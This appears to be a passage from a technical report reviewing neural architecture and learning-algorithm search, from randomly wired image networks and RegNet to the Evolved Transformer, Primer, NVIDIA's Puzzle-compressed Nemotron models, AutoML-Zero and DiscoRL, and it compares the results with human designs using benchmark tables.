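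### Networks wired at random

The cell spaces allow only a few kinds of wiring. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues tried a less restricted set, using standard methods for generating random graphs to choose the connections. Their best method places 32 nodes in a ring and links each to its four nearest neighbours. Then, with probability 0.75, it moves one end of each link to a random node. Each node adds up its inputs with learned weights and applies the same type of convolution. Each stage of the network is one random graph, and fixed rules shrink the image and double the number of filters between stages.

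Five randomly wired networks averaged 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 4.0 billion operations, while ResNet-50 scored 77.1% with 4.1 billion. The random networks had some extra regularization (techniques that limit overfitting), so the wiring may not account for the whole gap. At phone size, with about 580 million operations, random networks averaged 74.7%, the same as MobileNetV2. That was better than NASNet-A at 74.0% and DARTS at 73.1%, but a point below the best AmoebaNet.

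Accuracy typically varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points between random networks from the same recipe, while the averages of different recipes ranged from 70.7% to 73.8%. Xie and colleagues chose the recipe and its settings by trying a grid of them, so most of the difference in accuracy came from a human choice.

### Human designs catch up

Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, narrowed a search space by hand and used random sampling to check each step. They began with networks of four stages and four free choices per stage, about $10^{18}$ candidates in all. They trained 500 random small networks for ten passes each, looked at the distribution of errors, added a restriction and sampled again. Making the stages share two details of their building blocks changed nothing, so they kept that simplification. Requiring later stages to be wider improved the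 distribution, and so did requiring them to have more layers. In the best networks, the width of block $j$ also followed a nearly straight line,

$$u_j = w_0 + w_a\, j$$

rounded so that all blocks in a stage have the same width. The final space, RegNet, has six free numbers and about $3\times10^8$ candidates, and around 32 random draws are likely to include good ones.

For each network size, Radosavovic and colleagues took the best of 25 randomly drawn networks. With identical training, a RegNet scored 78.3% with 3.2 billion operations, compared with 76.8% for ResNet-50 with 4.1 billion. They also used their own plain training recipe to retrain EfficientNet, the family found by automated search. The times below are for a batch of 64 images on one GPU.

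| EfficientNet (billion operations) | Accuracy | Time | RegNet (billion operations) | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 (0.4) | 75.1% | 34 ms | 0.4 | 74.1% | 19 ms |
| B2 (1.0) | 76.6% | 68 ms | 0.8 | 76.3% | 22 ms |
| B4 (4.2) | 78.8% | 240 ms | 4.0 | 79.4% | 68 ms |
| B5 (9.9) | 78.5% | 504 ms | 8.0 | 79.9% | 113 ms |

EfficientNet was better at small sizes and RegNet at large ones, but the training recipe probably put the large EfficientNets at a disadvantage. It lasted only 100 passes over the data and used no regularization except weight decay, and B5 trained this way was less accurate than the smaller B4. B5's published accuracy, from a longer recipe with more regularization, was 83.3%.

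In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues, including Zoph, trained ResNets with a recipe close to EfficientNet's. This raised ResNet-200's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% without changing its architecture. The two largest gains came from label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence, and from lowering weight decay once other regularization was in place. Adding two human designs already in common use, squeeze-and-excitation and a set of small changes to the layers that shrink the image, raised accuracy to 83.4%.

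The resulting family of networks matched the accuracy of the EfficientNets and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs. Bello and colleagues also found that Tan and Le's scaling rule increases image resolution too quickly. Increasing it more slowly improved EfficientNet as well.

By 2022 the leading design was the Swin Transformer, a human-designed image network built on attention, which lets one part of the input draw directly on others. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) starts from ResNet-50, retrains it with the techniques used for attention networks, and then adopts Swin's design choices by hand, step by step, leaving out attention. The final network, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than Swin at the same computation, about 4.5 billion operations per image, and also at 15 billion.

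### Why the search space carries most of the gain

Random search does well when good candidates are common. If a share $q$ of the candidates is good enough, the chance that $n$ random draws include at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one candidate in 11 qualifies, 32 random draws include a qualifying one about 95% of the time. Even 5,000 draws include one only about 10% of the time when one candidate in 50,000 qualifies, as with the top cells of NAS-Bench-101. A person who narrows the search space well raises $q$, the share of candidates that qualify, before the program starts.

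Search can add little accuracy in the DARTS space because even the average candidate is good. If accuracies there follow a bell curve with the standard deviation that Yang and colleagues measured, the best of 24 random draws should be about 0.45 points above the average, the best of 700 about 0.7, and the best of a million only 1.1. The difference between a plain training recipe and a full one is much larger, at 3 points.

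Xie and colleagues similarly point to the rules that people had written into the NASNet search space. The fixed form of the cell, the set of allowed operations and the plan for stacking cells account for most of the quality of the resulting networks. Later work on language models that evolve code supports a similar conclusion.

*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concludes more harshly that a method which cannot beat random networks is failing to optimize at all. This seems too strong for such narrow spaces. When results across the whole space differ by only about a point and a new seed shifts a result by a tenth of a point, an effective search method can look much like an ineffective one. For the same reason, these ties with random search reveal little about which architectures remain undiscovered. They mostly show how little room for improvement was left in spaces that people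 had already filled with good designs.

### Wider spaces and hardware limits

Researchers in the field have replied that a better search method helps when good candidates are rarer, or when a network has to meet a hardware limit. The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) accepts that random search can find any architecture given enough compute, but says guided methods need less.

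NAS-Bench-101 supports the point about rare candidates, since evolution was about five times as fast as random search there. The methods also ranked in the same order in a subset of 64,500 cells as in the full table, although both are tiny compared with the spaces people normally search. In *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), where the task was to label every pixel of an image, 20 architectures from a trained controller reliably scored higher than 20 random ones, and still did after somewhat longer training. This comparison shows that the controller had learned something, but not that it beats the best of a large random sample. None of these results shows a large gain in final accuracy from a better searcher.

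Search has a better record under hardware limits. MnasNet ran 1.8 times as fast on a phone as a human design of similar accuracy, and in the table above EfficientNet-B0 is a full percentage point more accurate than the RegNet with the same operation count. But the advantage depends on the hardware. The search that produced B0 penalized arithmetic operations, and on a GPU a slightly larger RegNet was more accurate than B0 (75.5%) and faster (19 milliseconds against 34). These comparisons are also between searched networks and human designs, so they don't show whether the gains came from the search algorithm or the search space. Testing that would require drawing networks at random from the MnasNet space, timing them on the same phone and comparing the best with MnasNet.

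## Searches over the Transformer, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, researchers at Google turned the same kind of evolutionary search on the Transformer, a human design from 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models. Each of its layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention multiplies each token's current representation by learned weights to get three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values:

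$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax produces the weights. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It expands the token's representation to a longer list, applies an activation function and shrinks the result back to the original length. The original Transformer translated text with two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation. Most language models keep only the decoder.

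### The Evolved Transformer

In *The Evolved Transformer*, So, Liang and Le (2019) searched for a better translation network. Each candidate had 14 blocks, and each block had two inputs, with a choice of layer, normalization and activation function for each input. That gives about $7\times10^{115}$ possible networks, including the Transformer. They could therefore start evolution from the Transformer instead of random networks, which they called a warm start.

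Scoring candidates was the harder problem. Fully training one Transformer on the English-German task took 10 hours on a TPU chip, and none of the smaller proxy tasks tried predicted the full result well enough. "The Evolved Transformer" therefore used a staged evaluation called progressive dynamic hurdles. The first 5,000 candidates trained for 60,000 steps each, and the population's average score then became a hurdle. Later candidates that cleared it trained for another 60,000 steps. After 5,000 more candidates, the search added a second hurdle, and candidates that cleared both trained for a further 120,000 steps. Over 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never passed the first hurdle, so the search used 979 million training steps instead of 3.6 billion.

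The warm start mattered much more than the hurdles. In smaller trial searches that used both, the winning networks averaged a perplexity of 4.50, against 4.75 for the plain Transformer. Searches with the warm start but no hurdles reached 4.53 to 4.61 on the same compute. Searches with hurdles but a random start averaged 5.23, worse than the plain Transformer.

The final network kept the upper part of each Transformer block almost unchanged and added wide convolutions below it. Its advantage in translation was largest in small models:

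| Transformer size (million weights) | Transformer BLEU | Evolved Transformer BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 61 | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 125 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

The evolved networks also had 3 to 5% more weights. Because So and colleagues suspected that the large models were overfitting, they adjusted the depth of both designs, and the gain at the largest size rose to 0.3. Their best run set a record of 29.8, but a human design had already reached 29.7. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.7 for a sub-network that random search picked from one large Transformer. The Evolved Transformer is now best known for a dispute over how much carbon the search emitted.

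### Primer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched over programs built from much simpler parts, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Evolution starting from scratch would have to assemble even attention from these operations. Random networks were nearly as good as searched ones in the image spaces described earlier, but in this space 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer's broke down numerically within five minutes of training. The search therefore had to start from copies of the Transformer again.

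A candidate's score was its perplexity after a fixed amount of compute. A change that doubled the time per step could still improve the score if the model then needed only a third as many steps. With hurdles and shortened training, the average candidate took 1.1 hours on a TPU chip. The search tried about 25,000 candidates and retrained the best 100.

Two changes carried most of the gain. One squares the output of the activation function in the feed-forward part (squared ReLU). The other adds a small convolution after the queries, keys and values. For each number $q_t$ in the query of token $t$, it computes

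$$q'_t = a_0 q_t + a_1 q_{t-1} + a_2 q_{t-2}$$

with learned weights $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and does the same for keys and values. Attention can then compare short runs of tokens instead of single ones. Several other changes in the winning program did nothing, such as multiplying a result by −1.12, and one generally did harm.

So and colleagues claimed these compute multipliers:

| Model size | Compared with | Multiplier |
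|---|---|---|
| 35 million (the search task) | original Transformer | at least 1.7x |
| 110 million | original Transformer | at least 1.8x |
| 537 million | original T5, Google's 2019 language model | 4.2x |
| 537 million | T5 with later improvements | 2x |
| 1.9 billion | Transformer with GELU | 3x |

Primer's 4.2x speedup over the original T5 comes more from the weak baseline than from the search. The original T5 needed 15,700 TPU-hours to reach a perplexity of 13.25. The improved T5, with a simpler normalization and a gated activation function built on Swish, needed 4,600, and Primer needed 3,800. Changes that were already available therefore account for 3.4x, and Primer for a further 1.2x. Primer's 2x speedup over the improved T5 was measured at a perplexity of 12.69, which the improved T5 reached only at the end of its run, where its curve had flattened. As So and colleagues point out,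 training the baseline for too long can inflate such a figure, which is why they copied T5's published schedule exactly.

The 3x gain at 1.9 billion weights is also measured against a plain baseline, without the gated activation function. But the gain carried over to practical tasks. With equal compute, Primer beat that baseline on 15 of 27 tasks and lost on 2. All these runs used default hyperparameters, so neither model had the careful tuning that the hardest comparison requires.

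### Do the changes work in other people's code?

Earlier in 2021, Narang, Chung and colleagues, another group at Google, rebuilt many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and tested them under the same conditions, at about 223 million weights. They reported in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* that most brought no meaningful improvement. The Evolved Transformer was among them. Its loss was higher than the ordinary Transformer's (1.863 against 1.838) and its translation score was lower (26.58 against 26.62). It did better on one set of language-understanding tasks, but ran 12% fewer training steps per second.

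Most of the changes that helped were small, such as gated activation functions, or else added weights or slowed the model down. Some others came from the codebase used for the test, which suggests that a reported gain can depend partly on software details.

Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed, which may have put the Evolved Transformer at a disadvantage, because it had used its own learning-rate schedule in the original comparison. They argued that a really useful change should not need retuning. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the baseline.

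Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained models of 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens and averaged accuracy over 12 benchmarks. Only two changes beat the baseline after correction for the number of tests, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion weights. Primer's squared ReLU gained 0.5 points, which was not significant after the correction. At 3 billion weights it gained 0.9 points over a single baseline run. The researchers did not test Primer's convolutions.

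These results make a general 2x speedup from squared ReLU alone look unlikely, but they don't refute Primer, since a gain of half a point in accuracy could still go with a useful speedup. Zhao and colleagues' baseline follows the common design of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and contains neither Primer's convolutions nor the Evolved Transformer's. They also found two changes to attention that raised the loss by only 2 to 3% but lowered accuracy by 6 and 16 points. Both Google searches scored candidates by perplexity alone, which would barely reflect such a drop in accuracy.

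Apparent training speedups can also come from the learning-rate schedule. Models improve a lot as the learning rate falls towards zero, so a new method that has finished its schedule looks fast next to a baseline stopped halfway through. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) gave each method the same training time and let the baseline finish its schedule within it. Two methods that skip or copy layers during training then showed no benefit on downstream tasks after 24 hours. Primer's main comparisons avoid this error because they measure the baseline at the end of its run.

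### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

The main gain reported for Primer and the Evolved Transformer was a reduction in the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but little of that gain has held up outside the original papers. Since then, architecture search has been more successful at shrinking trained models, which reduces the compute and memory needed to produce each answer. That saving recurs every time the model is used, whereas a training saving is made once per model. Most of the evidence for these smaller models comes from NVIDIA's measurements of its own models on its own chips.

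*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's 80-layer language model. For each layer, it allowed six versions of attention and nine of the feed-forward part. Some versions were smaller, and others replaced the part with a single matrix or removed it. This gives $54^{80}$, or about $10^{138}$, possible networks, far too many to train even a representative sample.

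Their method avoids training any complete candidate during the search. It first trains each replacement part separately to imitate the output of the original part, using about a billion tokens. It then puts one replacement at a time into the original model and measures how far the model's predictions move. This gives a harm score $s_{ij}$ for option $j$ in layer $i$. The program also measures the running time $r_{ij}$ and memory use of every option on the actual GPU. Choosing the network is then a problem for a standard solver:

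$$\min_x \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij}=1\ \text{for each layer},\qquad \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}x_{ij}\le R$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if layer $i$ uses option $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the time allowed. Similar limits apply to memory. The solver takes seconds. The chosen network then trains on up to 45 billion tokens to match the original model's outputs, a process called distillation. Llama itself had trained on 15 trillion.

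The result, Nemotron-51B, produces 1.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens per second per GPU as its parent and keeps 98.4% of the parent's average benchmark accuracy. The largest loss was in summarization, where it kept 93%.

Selection mattered here, unlike in the image-cell searches. A network assembled at random from the same replacement parts, with the same speed and further training, averaged 74.0 on two benchmarks, against 84.3 for the searched network and 85.5 for the parent. This is a weaker baseline than the usual random search, which keeps the best of many draws. A greedy method that filled the layers one after another also did worse, scoring 70.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 78.4% for the solver's choice before distillation.

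Bercovich and colleagues also used search to shrink Llama-3.1-8B until it ran slightly faster than Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's human-designed small model. The searched model scored 74.0, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 70.4.

### Later Nemotron models and hybrids

The method's assumption that harm scores add up is weak, because shrinking one layer changes the input to later layers. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) therefore shrank their model in three rounds, with a short distillation and new scores after each. The parent model, Nemotron 3 Super, is a hybrid with only eight attention layers. Most of its layers are either Mamba layers, which keep a running memory of fixed size, or groups of small feed-forward networks called experts, of which each token uses only a few.

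The search left very different amounts of expert capacity in different layers, from 9% to 62% of the parent's. Software engineering suffered most from the shrinking, and the researchers added reinforcement learning to recover it. Throughput and quality compare with the parent models as follows:

| Parent | Searched model | Speed relative to parent | Quality relative to parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Nemotron-51B | 1.8x to 2.2x throughput | 98.4% |
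| Llama-3.1-8B | unnamed, for a consumer GPU | 1.7x throughput | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | base of Nemotron Ultra 253B | 1.5x lower latency (target) | 99.5% |
| Nemotron-H-56B | Nemotron-H-47B | about 1.2x throughput | 99.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (121B) | Puzzle-75B | about 2x throughput at equal speed per user | close to the parent's |

The percentages average different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the models. Memory can matter as much as speed, because attention has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which limits how many requests fit on a GPU. When inputs are a million tokens long, one GPU can handle eight requests at once with Puzzle-75B but only one with its parent. The same limit helps to explain why, in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026), a shrunken version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss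 ran 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast as its parent on a single GPU. The parent often had room for only one request. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA went on to compress a model to run locally in 24 gigabytes of memory.

The Nemotron-H figures help separate the contribution of search from that of human design. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that its 56-billion-weight hybrid, which people designed, generated 2.4 times as many tokens per second as Llama-3.1-70B. The compressed version generated 2.9 times as many, so compression added a factor of about 1.2. Puzzle-style searches choose how much of each known part to keep in each layer, without inventing new parts. Their success is good evidence that trained models have spare capacity, but weak evidence about how many better designs remain undiscovered.

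Jet-Nemotron (2025), by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, also starts its search after training, but it converts the model into a hybrid that keeps ordinary attention in some layers and uses linear attention in others. Linear attention, like Mamba, has a memory of fixed size, so it saves more as the text gets longer. *DASH* (2026) reports that Jet-Nemotron used 200 billion tokens for the search and 400 billion for training. DASH finds a hybrid by gradient descent, as DARTS does, and uses 12.3 million tokens for the search and 700 million for training. The comparison shows how few tokens such a search can use, but it doesn't show which method finds the better network, because the two start from different models.

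*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) is a partial exception to the pattern of shrinking finished models, since it describes a search for small hybrids to train as new models. The project's main aim was low latency, but when the search aimed for the best quality at a given size, the result beat all the 500-million-weight baselines in the comparison by at least 1.2 points on commonsense reasoning.

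## Searching for whole learning algorithms, from AutoML-Zero to DiscoRL, 2020 to 2025

The searches described so far changed what a network computes, while people still decided how it learns. Every candidate trained by gradient descent, using backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients backwards from the error, layer by layer. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *AutoML-Zero*. They searched for complete learning algorithms, written as short programs in basic mathematics, and started from empty programs.

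### Programs made of school mathematics

Each candidate program has a small memory with numbered slots for scalars (single numbers), vectors and matrices, all zero at first. No slot is designated as a weight or a learning rate. Three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn, act on this memory. Setup runs once. Then, for each training example, the system writes the input into a vector slot, runs Predict, reads the prediction from a scalar slot, writes the correct answer into another slot and runs Learn. After training, it runs only Predict on new examples and measures the error.

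The instructions come from a list of 65 operations, such as adding two vectors, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives, so a program that uses gradients has to compute them from simpler operations.

The search used the evolutionary loop that Real and an earlier team had applied to image cells. A mutation inserted or removed an instruction, changed one argument, or randomized all the instructions in one function. The proxy tasks were tiny. A typical one was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart after a random projection had reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. One ordinary processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, partly because of two shortcuts. The search skipped programs whose first 20 predictions matched those of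 an earlier one, which gave a 4x speedup. It also stopped weak programs early, using hurdles like those in the Evolved Transformer search, which gave a further 5x.

### Random search falls behind

Good candidates are common in the image-cell spaces but extremely rare here. Real and colleagues measured how many random programs it took to find one that matched a hand-designed reference. To make random search feasible, they allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each function. Even then, on linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of eight inputs, only about one random program in $10^7$ beat a linear model trained by gradient descent. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search.

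Across four types of regression task, evolution's advantage over random search grew as acceptable programs became rarer. Even for a trivial task, good programs can be as rare as one in $10^{12}$, and a processor core sampling 10,000 programs per second would need about three years to sample that many. Random search found no solution on nonlinear data.

### An evolved program that trains a neural network

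For the nonlinear test, the correct answers came from "teacher" networks, which have two layers and random fixed weights. When the search used a single teacher, evolution wrote that teacher's weights into the program as constants. With 100 teachers, no single set of weights fits them all, so a program has to find the weights from examples, and the search produced one that does.

Its Setup function fills a matrix $W$ and a vector $w$ with small random numbers and sets a learning rate $\eta$. For an input $x$, Predict computes

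$$h = Wx \qquad \hat y = w\cdot\max(0,h)$$

This is a two-layer network with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Learn compares the prediction with the correct answer $y$ and changes both sets of weights:

$$e = y-\hat y \qquad W \leftarrow W+\eta\, e\,(w\odot \mathbf 1_{h>0})\,x^\top \qquad w \leftarrow w+\eta\, e\,\mathbf 1_{h>0}$$

Here $\mathbf 1_{h>0}$ is a vector with a 1 wherever $h$ is positive and a 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The change to $W$ is exactly what backpropagation and gradient descent give for squared error, but the change to $w$ is an approximation that uses $\mathbf 1_{h>0}$ where the exact version has $\max(0,h)$. The evolved update to $w$ therefore reflects which units were active but not how strongly.

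The search was much easier in this experiment because it could use only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and the number of instructions in each function was fixed in advance. The result shows that evolution can correctly combine known parts that someone has already selected.

### Results on small images

The main experiments removed those restrictions. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, functions could grow or shrink, and all programs started empty. Each run used 10,000 processor cores for five days. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used.

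Real and colleagues took the best program, tuned its constants on full-size images and compared it with two human designs. They gave each of these as much compute for tuning as they had spent on discovering and tuning the evolved program. All the tasks have two classes:

| Images | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
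| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The program therefore beat tuned baselines, and the gain carried over to other data. But these baselines are weak for images because they lack convolutions, which the search space could not express either. The compact convolutional network from the start of this report reaches 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while choosing among all ten classes.

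The winning program is not a two-layer network. It adds random noise $u$ to the input in one copy, subtracts it in another, and multiplies both copies by a single weight matrix:

$$a=x+u \qquad b=x-u \qquad o=a^\top W b$$

It correctly computes the gradient as $g=(y-p)\,ab^\top$, where $p$ is the predicted probability obtained from $o$, and divides $g$ by its length, so the step size does not depend on the size of the error. For its final predictions it uses the sum of all the weight matrices it had during training. Predict ends by replacing $W$ with this running sum, and Learn begins by restoring the current $W$. The swap has no effect during training because the two functions alternate, but afterwards only Predict runs, so the sum stays in place.

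Removing the summed weights lowered accuracy by 4.11 points, even after retuning. Removing the product of the two copies lowered it by 1.46 points, removing the normalized gradient by 1.20, and removing the noise by 0.16.

### Rediscovered techniques

All four features have precedents, most of which Real and colleagues cite. Multiplying inputs together and normalizing gradients were established methods. Summing the weights has the same effect as averaging them, as an algorithm from 2002 does, because dividing by the number of steps does not change the predicted class.

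The search found more techniques when it started from the two-layer network and faced a particular difficulty. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a ReLU with added noise, a known technique that resembles dropout (randomly switching off units during training), compared with none of 30 runs with 800 examples. With 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls over time, compared with 3 of 30 with 100 passes. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weight matrix.

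That last find is the only one without an obvious precedent, and Real and colleagues could not explain it. It may not be a useful idea, because evolved programs sometimes computed a setting from whatever quantity happened to have a good value on the search tasks. One program used the length of a vector as its learning rate, which stopped being a good value when the inputs grew. The researchers had to find such lines and replace them by hand.

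AutoML-Zero rediscovered about half a dozen known techniques but added nothing clearly new that people could use. This is some evidence about which ideas its search could find.

### Why AutoML-Zero did not scale

Some of the obstacles came from the programming language. The programs process one example at a time, so they cannot express methods that work on batches. The language has no loops or function calls, so evolution has to discover every additional layer separately.

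The larger obstacle is probably the time it takes to score each program, which adding loops would not reduce. AutoML-Zero needed to score thousands of programs per second on every core. Primer's candidates took about an hour each, so its search could try only about 25,000. If acceptable programs are as rare as one in $10^7$, a search of that size starting from empty programs would almost certainly find none.

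The search often failed even on tiny tasks. In a simplified version of the experiment with 1,000 cores, none of 30 runs with the basic method beat a plain neural network. When the search also used the duplicate check, the hurdles, exchange of programs between cores and a second set of images (handwritten digits), 53% of runs did.

Later searches over basic operations started from a working algorithm instead. Primer started from the Transformer, and the search behind Lion, which built on AutoML-Zero, started from an existing optimizer. Research on replacing backpropagation itself is still small-scale. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Deny, 2026) fits a separate loss for each layer as a weighted sum of simple products, but tests the method only on small networks and minimal datasets.

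### Learning rules for agents

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. A learning rule turns that experience into changes to the agent's weights. Learning from rewards is harder than learning from labelled examples, because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. DQN, a human-designed rule from 2015, trains a network to estimate the future reward from each action. The training target is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next moment. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. PPO, another standard rule, directly adjusts the agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

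Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) extended program search to reinforcement learning, where more parts of the algorithm are open to change. Another approach represents the learning rule as a neural network and trains it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) used this approach to learn a rule that also determines what the agent should predict. The rule was trained on simple tasks such as grid worlds and then transferred to Atari video games. By 2022, though, rules learned with so little built-in structure still had not beaten hand-designed ones.

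### How DiscoRL works

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their article in *Nature*, describes DiscoRL, a learning rule from Google DeepMind. The rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, with weights $\eta$. The agent it trains produces a policy $\pi$, an ordinary estimate of future reward, and two lists of numbers, $y$ and $z$, to which the designers gave no meaning. The list $y$ depends on the current situation, and $z$ depends on both the situation and the action.

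The meta-network reads a short stretch of play, working backwards in time through the agent's outputs, the rewards and any signal that the game ended. It outputs targets for the policy and the two lists, written $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. The agent then adjusts its own weights $\theta$ to move towards them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reduces the agent's loss to a sum of distances, averaged over its experience:

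$$\ell=d(\pi,\hat\pi)+d(y,\hat y)+d(z,\hat z)+\ell_{\text{extra}}$$

where $d$ measures how far an output is from its target, and $\ell_{\text{extra}}$ covers the ordinary estimate of future reward and one further prediction, which have separate targets. Because $y$ and $z$ start without a meaning, training the rule can give them one.

At first the meta-network is random, and so are its targets. Many agents train in parallel under the same rule, each in its own environment, and the program improves the rule by following the meta-gradient:

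$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta}\approx\text{average over agents of}\;\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\eta}$$

Here $J$ is the reward that the agents earn. The factor on the right is the effect of a small change in the rule on an agent's weights, and the one before it is the effect of those weights on reward. DARTS has the same nested structure but differentiates through only one training step, while DiscoRL differentiates through a series of them.

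That uses a lot of memory, because a standard implementation stores intermediate results from every update. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) used a symmetry in the second derivatives to cut memory by more than 10x in some setups and running time by up to 25%. But a meta-gradient shows which way to change every weight in the rule at once, whereas AutoML-Zero got a single score from each program it tried.

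### Results on Atari and unseen games

The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on them, higher than the published hand-designed rules. This score is the average of the middle half of the results, on the standard scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The second version, Disco103, was trained on 103 environments: the Atari games plus ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks.

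| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | trained on it; above published rules | trained on it; similar |
| ProcGen | unseen; above published methods | trained on it; higher than Disco57 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | unseen; competitive | unseen; human level |
| NetHack (a dungeon game) | unseen; third on a 2021 contest's leaderboard | unseen; higher than Disco57 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | unseen; lower than Disco103 | unseen; close to MuZero, a leading human-designed method |

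The Atari result is less convincing than the results on unseen games because researchers had fitted the rule to those same Atari games, although every agent started from scratch. No search described so far had beaten or matched human designs across such different tasks. Oh and colleagues also report that the rule works for agents with many more weights, and much more data, than those used in discovery. By these measures, DiscoRL is the strongest case of a large gain from automated search. However, its results are game scores, and there is no simple way to convert them into a compute multiplier like Muon's.

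The search for Disco57 ran 128 agents on 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, or about 2,700 core-days. The search for Disco103 ran 206 agents on 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 5,100 core-days. The best Atari rule appeared after roughly 600 million steps per game, about as many as in three ordinary full-length experiments on each game.

Part of what DiscoRL found was already known as bootstrapping. Its current targets depend strongly on the agent's later predictions, although nobody had built this dependence into the extra predictions. Other parts seem to be new. Some of the extra predictions spike before large rewards, and some carry information about how random the agent's future choices will be. They are not simply estimates of future reward. But the rule is still a set of network weights, and nobody has yet turned it into an equation that people could understand and reuse elsewhere, as they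 can with Lion.

People also designed much of the system, including the agent's network, the ordinary reward estimate and the form of the loss. Most of the evidence comes from games with a fixed set of actions, so we can infer little from it about tasks like robot control, where actions are continuous. It is also hard to tell how much the search method contributed to the results. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complained of a severe lack of comparisons between methods for learning such rules.

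### Independent tests in 2026

Google DeepMind released Disco103, and others have since tested it on small problems, with mixed results. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks, five agents per task, and compared Disco103 with DQN:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
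| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six, which suggests that Disco103 is not a better default for small jobs. This does not contradict the Atari result, because Oh and colleagues trained large agents on images for 200 million steps, while Gaspard's agents received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images.

Gaspard also trained a new rule from scratch on 16 games made from random neural networks, using about 1/150 of the experience that Disco57 had needed to reach its best rule. Agents that used the new rule beat agents that used the untrained rule on all 16 games, on four more games of the same kind and on the six tasks in the table. However, they did worse than DQN on all six tasks.

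Luo (2026) found a similar split in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*. Disco103 beat DQN in a continuous version of a ball-catching game (0.94 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect play) and lost to it on a tracking task (0.73 against 0.96). When Luo reversed the controls partway through training, DQN did slightly better than Disco103 if both learned from equally large stores of old experience. DQN recovered much worse than Disco103 when it had the larger store, because most of that experience was now misleading.

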